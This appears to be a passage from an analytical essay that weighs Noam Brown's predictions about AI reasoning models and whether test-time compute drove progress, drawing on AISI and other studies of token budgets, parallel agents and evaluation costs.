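According to Xiaoxiao's *Even Top Researchers No Longer Dare Predict AI Three Months Ahead* (2026), another Chinese account, Brown had concluded from the trend that a solution to a Millennium problem was unlikely in 2026, probably would not come in 2027, and might come in 2028. By the table's figures, that forecast implies that such a problem takes one mathematician about a year, which seems low. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, and assuming seven years of full-time work would move the date to 2029.

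The solution came in September 2026, when the rule allowed only for problems that take a person about 22 hours. According to Xu, Brown had made a bet two weeks earlier with a researcher at a leading lab who thought it would take until after 2027. Brown admitted that they, too, had expected it later. A researcher who worked on the solution told Brown that they used to feel able to predict AI progress a year ahead, but would now try only three months.

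The rule's tenfold annual growth was low even by the dates available in 2025. GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K problems in March 2023, and the Olympiad gold came 28 months later. Going from 5 seconds to 100 minutes in that time is a 1,200-fold increase, or about 21-fold a year. At the same pace, another 1,200-fold increase would reach 2,000 hours, or a year's work, in November 2027. That is still later than 2026, and the date depends on when one counts each test as passed, but a change in the growth rate can move a forecast like this a lot.

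In an interview with Epoch AI, Litt said that human solving time is not a great way to think about difficulty. The time limit at an Olympiad gives only an upper bound on how hard a problem is for the best contestants. An unsolved problem has no such bound, because nobody knows how long a person would have needed. So the September result shows that Brown's forecast was too late, but not how fast the underlying ability grew.

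### How much credit does Brown deserve?

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had also been too cautious. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the score had reached 94% by September.

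Brown's predictions look most like those of Todd's experts. They got the direction right and underestimated the speed, at least in mathematics. On the Millennium problems, Brown was still well ahead of the forecasters on Metaculus (2024), a prediction site, where the median estimate in June 2026 was December 2035. That question had only 17 forecasters and also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so the gap between 2028 and 2035 somewhat exaggerates Brown's advantage. A fuller comparison isn't possible because many of the forecasts Todd scored were numerical and most of Brown's were not, and a prediction like "AI will not plateau" is much easier to get right than a benchmark score.

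Brown also had information that outside forecasters lacked. Brown told Latent Space that the trajectory had been "pretty clear, pretty early on" in o1's development, and that events since then had gone much as they expected. When Brown predicted in December 2024 that progress would continue, they had already seen o3's results. After the Olympiad, they wrote that people at leading labs usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, though this result had surprised many researchers even at OpenAI.

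This makes the predictions less impressive as forecasting, but no less useful to the people who heard them. An outsider who believed Brown in October 2024 would have had a more accurate picture of the next year than one who believed the reports of a slowdown. But it was hard to know whether to believe him, because he works for a company that benefits when people expect its models to improve. Only his remote-work prediction looks clearly too optimistic, and his prediction about the Millennium problem was too pessimistic.

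The July 2025 prediction deserves the most credit. Brown made it ten months before the mathematical result, too early for a few months' advance knowledge to have revealed it, and when well-informed mathematicians still doubted that contest success would soon lead to research. His 2028 estimate shows how little inside knowledge can help over a longer period, since he worked at the company that solved the problem and still expected the solution later than it came.

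Outsiders may find such predictions even harder to judge in future. According to Xu, Brown said in the September 2026 interview that OpenAI's internal models had already answered several open mathematical questions that publicly available models could not. As progress speeds up, they expect released models to fall significantly further behind labs' internal ones.

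## Was longer thinking the cause of the progress?

Brown expected progress to continue after o1 because test-time compute gave developers a new way to improve their models. Progress did continue, but over the same two years developers also trained their models more, and in new ways, so his forecast could have come true for a different reason.

OpenAI's charts for o1 pointed to two causes. One shows the model's accuracy on the AIME rising with training compute, and the other shows it rising with test-time compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the first kind more precisely as post-training compute, which was used after pretraining to teach o1 to reason through reinforcement learning.

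### What the logarithmic axis hides

In the second chart, accuracy rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of test-time compute, as *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* puts it. Multiplying the compute by ten therefore adds about the same number of percentage points each time. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, so the example here uses invented ones. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly when it spends one cent on each, and gains 15 points with every tenfold increase:

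| Spending per question | Accuracy | Extra cost of the last 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 20% | |
| $0.10 | 35% | $0.09 |
| $1 | 50% | $0.90 |
| $10 | 65% | $9 |
| $100 | 80% | $90 |

These five results are evenly spaced and form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis 10 centimetres wide, the first four would all fall within the first centimetre.

Ord made this criticism in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* in January 2025. Steady progress on such a chart requires exponentially rising spending, which is typical of brute force. Another team had run language models up to thousands of times on the same problem and kept the best answer. Their curves also looked straight between about 20% and 80%, so the shape of o1's curve could not show that o1 was doing anything cleverer. Ord guessed that it was, because otherwise OpenAI probably wouldn't have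 needed so long to develop it.

Ord had a similar complaint about o3's results on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The cheaper o3 run used more than 10 times as much compute as the cheaper o1 run, and the expensive o3 run used more than 1,000 times as much. The expensive run cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the test. Because the two models never ran at the same cost, nobody outside the company could tell how much of the gain came from a better model. Ord would have been more impressed if o3's score had risen faster with added compute or levelled off at a higher point.

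Ord is right about the cost, but percentage scores can make the returns look worse than they are. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, examined 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The minimum number of tokens any model needed for a task rose with the time a skilled person would take to do it. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. If a test mixes tasks of very different lengths, each tenfold increase in the token budget may add only a few percentage points, but those points come from much longer tasks.

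The gains look larger when measured by task length. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task that the best models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Returns still diminished, since 20 times as many tokens made the tasks only 7 times as long, but this looks very different from a model guessing over and over.

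### Thinking longer or thinking better?

In June 2025, Brown told Latent Space that models were learning to do more with the same amount of test-time compute, and that people underappreciated this. That partly answers the cost problem, though Brown didn't mention Ord. Brown's example was o3, which was far better than o1-preview without thinking radically longer. The comparison fits ordinary use of o3 better than the $3,000 puzzles.

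It also weakens the simplest version of Brown's case. If o3 did much better without taking much more time, extra time explains little of the improvement between the two models, and most of it must have come from training o3 to use its time better.

Researchers can separate the two causes by comparing models at the same budget. Brown did this in a June 2026 essay, comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 at equal numbers of tokens instead of giving each model a single score. That month, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger comparison at AISI. It covered three generations of models from each of two companies, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Every model used the same simple scaffold, which summarised earlier work when it grew too long and let the model submit new answers. On each task, each model made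 five attempts with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without.

The table shows how much the average score rose when McFadyen and colleagues went beyond the budgets that published tests typically use.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
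| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The small gains on the two software tests are unsurprising, because their typical budgets were already large and the increase was less than twofold. The HealthBench result is more informative, because using 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The large gains also call for some caution. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one.

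McFadyen and colleagues then asked why newer models did better. Newer models could solve more of the problems on all six tests they analysed, including a set of cybersecurity tasks. They also solved the problems within their reach more reliably on five of the six. They used fewer tokens per solved problem on four tests, but there was no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

This supports Brown's claim if "more efficient" means getting more done with a given budget. It is weaker evidence that models are learning to solve the same problems with less thought. Either way, the budgets were the same, so much of the progress between generations came from better models.

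But better models also made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept going. AISI found that the trend in the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was about 60% steeper over the past year when it allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. A good part of the progress was therefore visible only with large budgets.

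This is what one would expect from Brown's own conditions. Extra thinking helps only if the base model is capable enough, and Web Directions reports his later example that GPT-3 could not have made use of a $10 million test-time budget. Thinking also does little to help a model recall facts, such as the capital of Bhutan. HealthBench may partly test recall, but McFadyen and colleagues could not rule out problems with their scaffold or the grading.

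If better models gain more from longer thinking, we can't assign a fixed share of the progress to either training or thinking. Brown was right that test-time compute mattered, but it was not an alternative to training, because training determined how much the extra compute helped.

### Does o1 show that search works?

Brown came to this view through search in poker, but o1 does not search the way Libratus did. Libratus ran an algorithm to solve an explicit model of the rest of the game. o1 writes text using whatever method it learned through reinforcement learning, without a separate program to list its options or calculate their values.

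A model can still search, in the broad sense of the word, through the text it writes. Brown said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026 that reasoning models go through different cases, rule out possibilities and build on what they have found. When a model tries one approach, fails and returns to an earlier step, it is working out the consequences of its options before it answers.

Brown's argument relies on this broad sense. In the 2026 Stanford slides, Brown shows AlphaGo Zero with and without search, asks whether language models have a general way to scale inference compute, and then turns to chain of thought and o1. In June 2025, Brown compared the development of language models with that of AlphaGo, which first learned from human games and then added a large amount of computation during play. This second step was Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaGo and reasoning in text in language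 models.

The poker work showed that a program can gain a great deal by computing more before it acts. That general lesson carries over to o1, but the poker algorithms and their guarantees do not. Brown and Sandholm could prove a limit on how much an opponent would gain from errors in Libratus's estimates, but there is no such limit on the harm a mistaken chain of thought can do. The 100,000-fold figure does not carry over either. Brown and Sandholm could switch off search in Libratus and measure how much worse it played. In o1, the same network produces the thoughts and the answer, and training made it rely on the thoughts, so removing them would not show how good a model the same training effort could have produced without them.

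If anything, o1 is evidence against using explicit search in language models. Lightman recalled that OpenAI's special-purpose systems for mathematics did worse than a model that simply thought for longer. Brown was right, from his experience with poker, that more computation at test time would help, but someone who copied the poker method too closely might have spent years building a tree search for text.

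### Thinking for longer than in training

A model may also have to learn how to use long stretches of thought. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes gains within the amount of compute a model used per task in training from gains beyond it. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on a training problem. It may improve steadily up to 100,000 tokens and then stop improving, or it may keep improving at a million, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation".

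A few unusually long training problems could blur this distinction, so Tillman sets the boundary at an amount N such that 99% of the training compute went to tasks using no more than N each. Tillman then compares performance beyond N with the trend below it. If f is the curve fitted below N, performance at a larger amount C is

f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)].

If p = 1, the old trend continues, and if p = 0, extra compute no longer helps. In the invented example above, suppose N corresponds to $1 per question, where the model scores 50%. If the old trend continued, it would score 80% at $100. If it actually scores 65%, it has made half of the predicted gain, so p is 0.5.

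Tillman thinks o1 was in the first group and that labs began to master extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. If so, the part of o1's curve that OpenAI could use depended on how long the model was trained to think. Outsiders can rarely check this, because labs do not publish how much compute their models use on each training task. Tillman still thinks test-time scaling, mainly through long chains of thought, has probably sped up AI progress overall. This agrees with Brown about the cause, but implies that early test-time scaling depended more on training than a chart of test-time compute suggests.

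Extrapolation matters most for Brown's hope that models would think for days or weeks. Without it, a model would need to practice on tasks that long, and each attempt would be slow and expensive. One test suggests that models could not yet make good use of that much time. Mang's *Humans Still Beat AI in the Long Horizon* used a two-week programming contest from 2022 and found that AI agents stopped improving within 24 hours, while the best human contestants kept improving for the full two weeks.

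### Cost and waiting time

Brown named two possible ceilings in the June 2025 interview, cost and waiting time. There is a limit to what anyone will spend on an answer. On waiting time, Brown described models going from three minutes of thought to three hours, then three days, then three weeks. Researchers can run 480 three-minute experiments in a row in a day, but only 17 three-week experiments in a row in a year. They can run many experiments in parallel, but often they need one result before choosing the next experiment. Brown called this the "strongest case for long timelines", and thought it could be a particular problem in drug discovery, where testing whether a drug extends life takes years however fast the model thinks.

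Agents working in parallel finish a task sooner, but none of them has the whole context, and they may repeat one another's work. According to Lin, Brown said that on some tests four agents finished in half the time of one. Four agents working half as long use twice as much compute. Sixteen agents showed a similar pattern with slightly lower efficiency. The gain also depends on how easily the task can be divided. Web research is easy to divide, mathematics fairly easy, and a novel probably very hard.

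OpenAI's published measurements stopped at about 16 agents, far fewer than the 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. If speed kept rising with the square root of the number of agents, as it did from one agent to four, 10,000 agents would be 100 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed 8,800 hours, or about a year, to do what they did in 88 hours. This is a rough illustration, and the true figure could be very different. Brown said OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent, and that testing properly at that scale would cost too much.

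Even so, Brown would not give the multi-agent system even 10% of the credit for the result. Most of it, in Brown's view, belonged to a very capable general model that could run for a long time and think in parallel. Brown works on multi-agent systems and so had little reason to play them down, but the 10% is a judgment, because there was no comparison run to measure it. It also concerns what made the problem solvable, rather than how soon it was solved. If the illustration is even roughly right, the agents may have added little to what the model could eventually solve but still brought the answer forward by a year, to September 2026.

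Other evidence fits this division between ability and speed. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models scored lower with the split budget. These attempts were independent, whereas OpenAI's agents could send each other messages, so the result is only indirect evidence about the Navier–Stokes run. The writer Naam (2026) reviewed experiments with parallel agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* and also concluded that they add more speed than ability, with returns that diminish very quickly.

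Parallel agents do not remove the wait for experiments. Naam notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. In September 2026 Brown still expected that having to train models and wait for results would limit how much AI could speed up AI research. According to Xu, they thought even a threefold acceleration would be enormous. The concern dated from 2025 and remained after a year of fast progress, much of it in mathematics, where the only delay is usually the model's own thinking time.

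### What small safety tests can miss

If a model's ability depends on how much compute it uses, a safety test that uses little compute may miss dangerous abilities that a well-funded user could bring out. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, Brown argues that single scores hide trends in safety as well as in ability. Brown proposes reporting performance as a curve against compute, and wants AI companies to allow for realistic heavy use in their preparedness frameworks, which are their policies for handling dangerous abilities.

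One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Every model would have failed under the 2.5-million-token limit that AISI had earlier used for its shorter cybersecurity tasks. About 8% of those shorter tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

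AISI now tests leading models at several budgets. In July 2026 METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, cited Brown's appeal when it introduced an "expenditure horizon". It measures how spending affects a model's results on problems that people have already worked hard to optimise.

Such curves cost much more to produce than single scores, and their upper ends cost the most. AISI is trying to predict expensive results from cheaper runs, but this is difficult because some curves in its own study flatten early while others are still rising at the largest budget tested. Testing time is also a problem. Xu reports Brown's warning that labs release a new model about every two months, while the tasks models can work on may soon last three months. A lab that kept to that schedule would have to release a model before it could finish testing it on its longest tasks.
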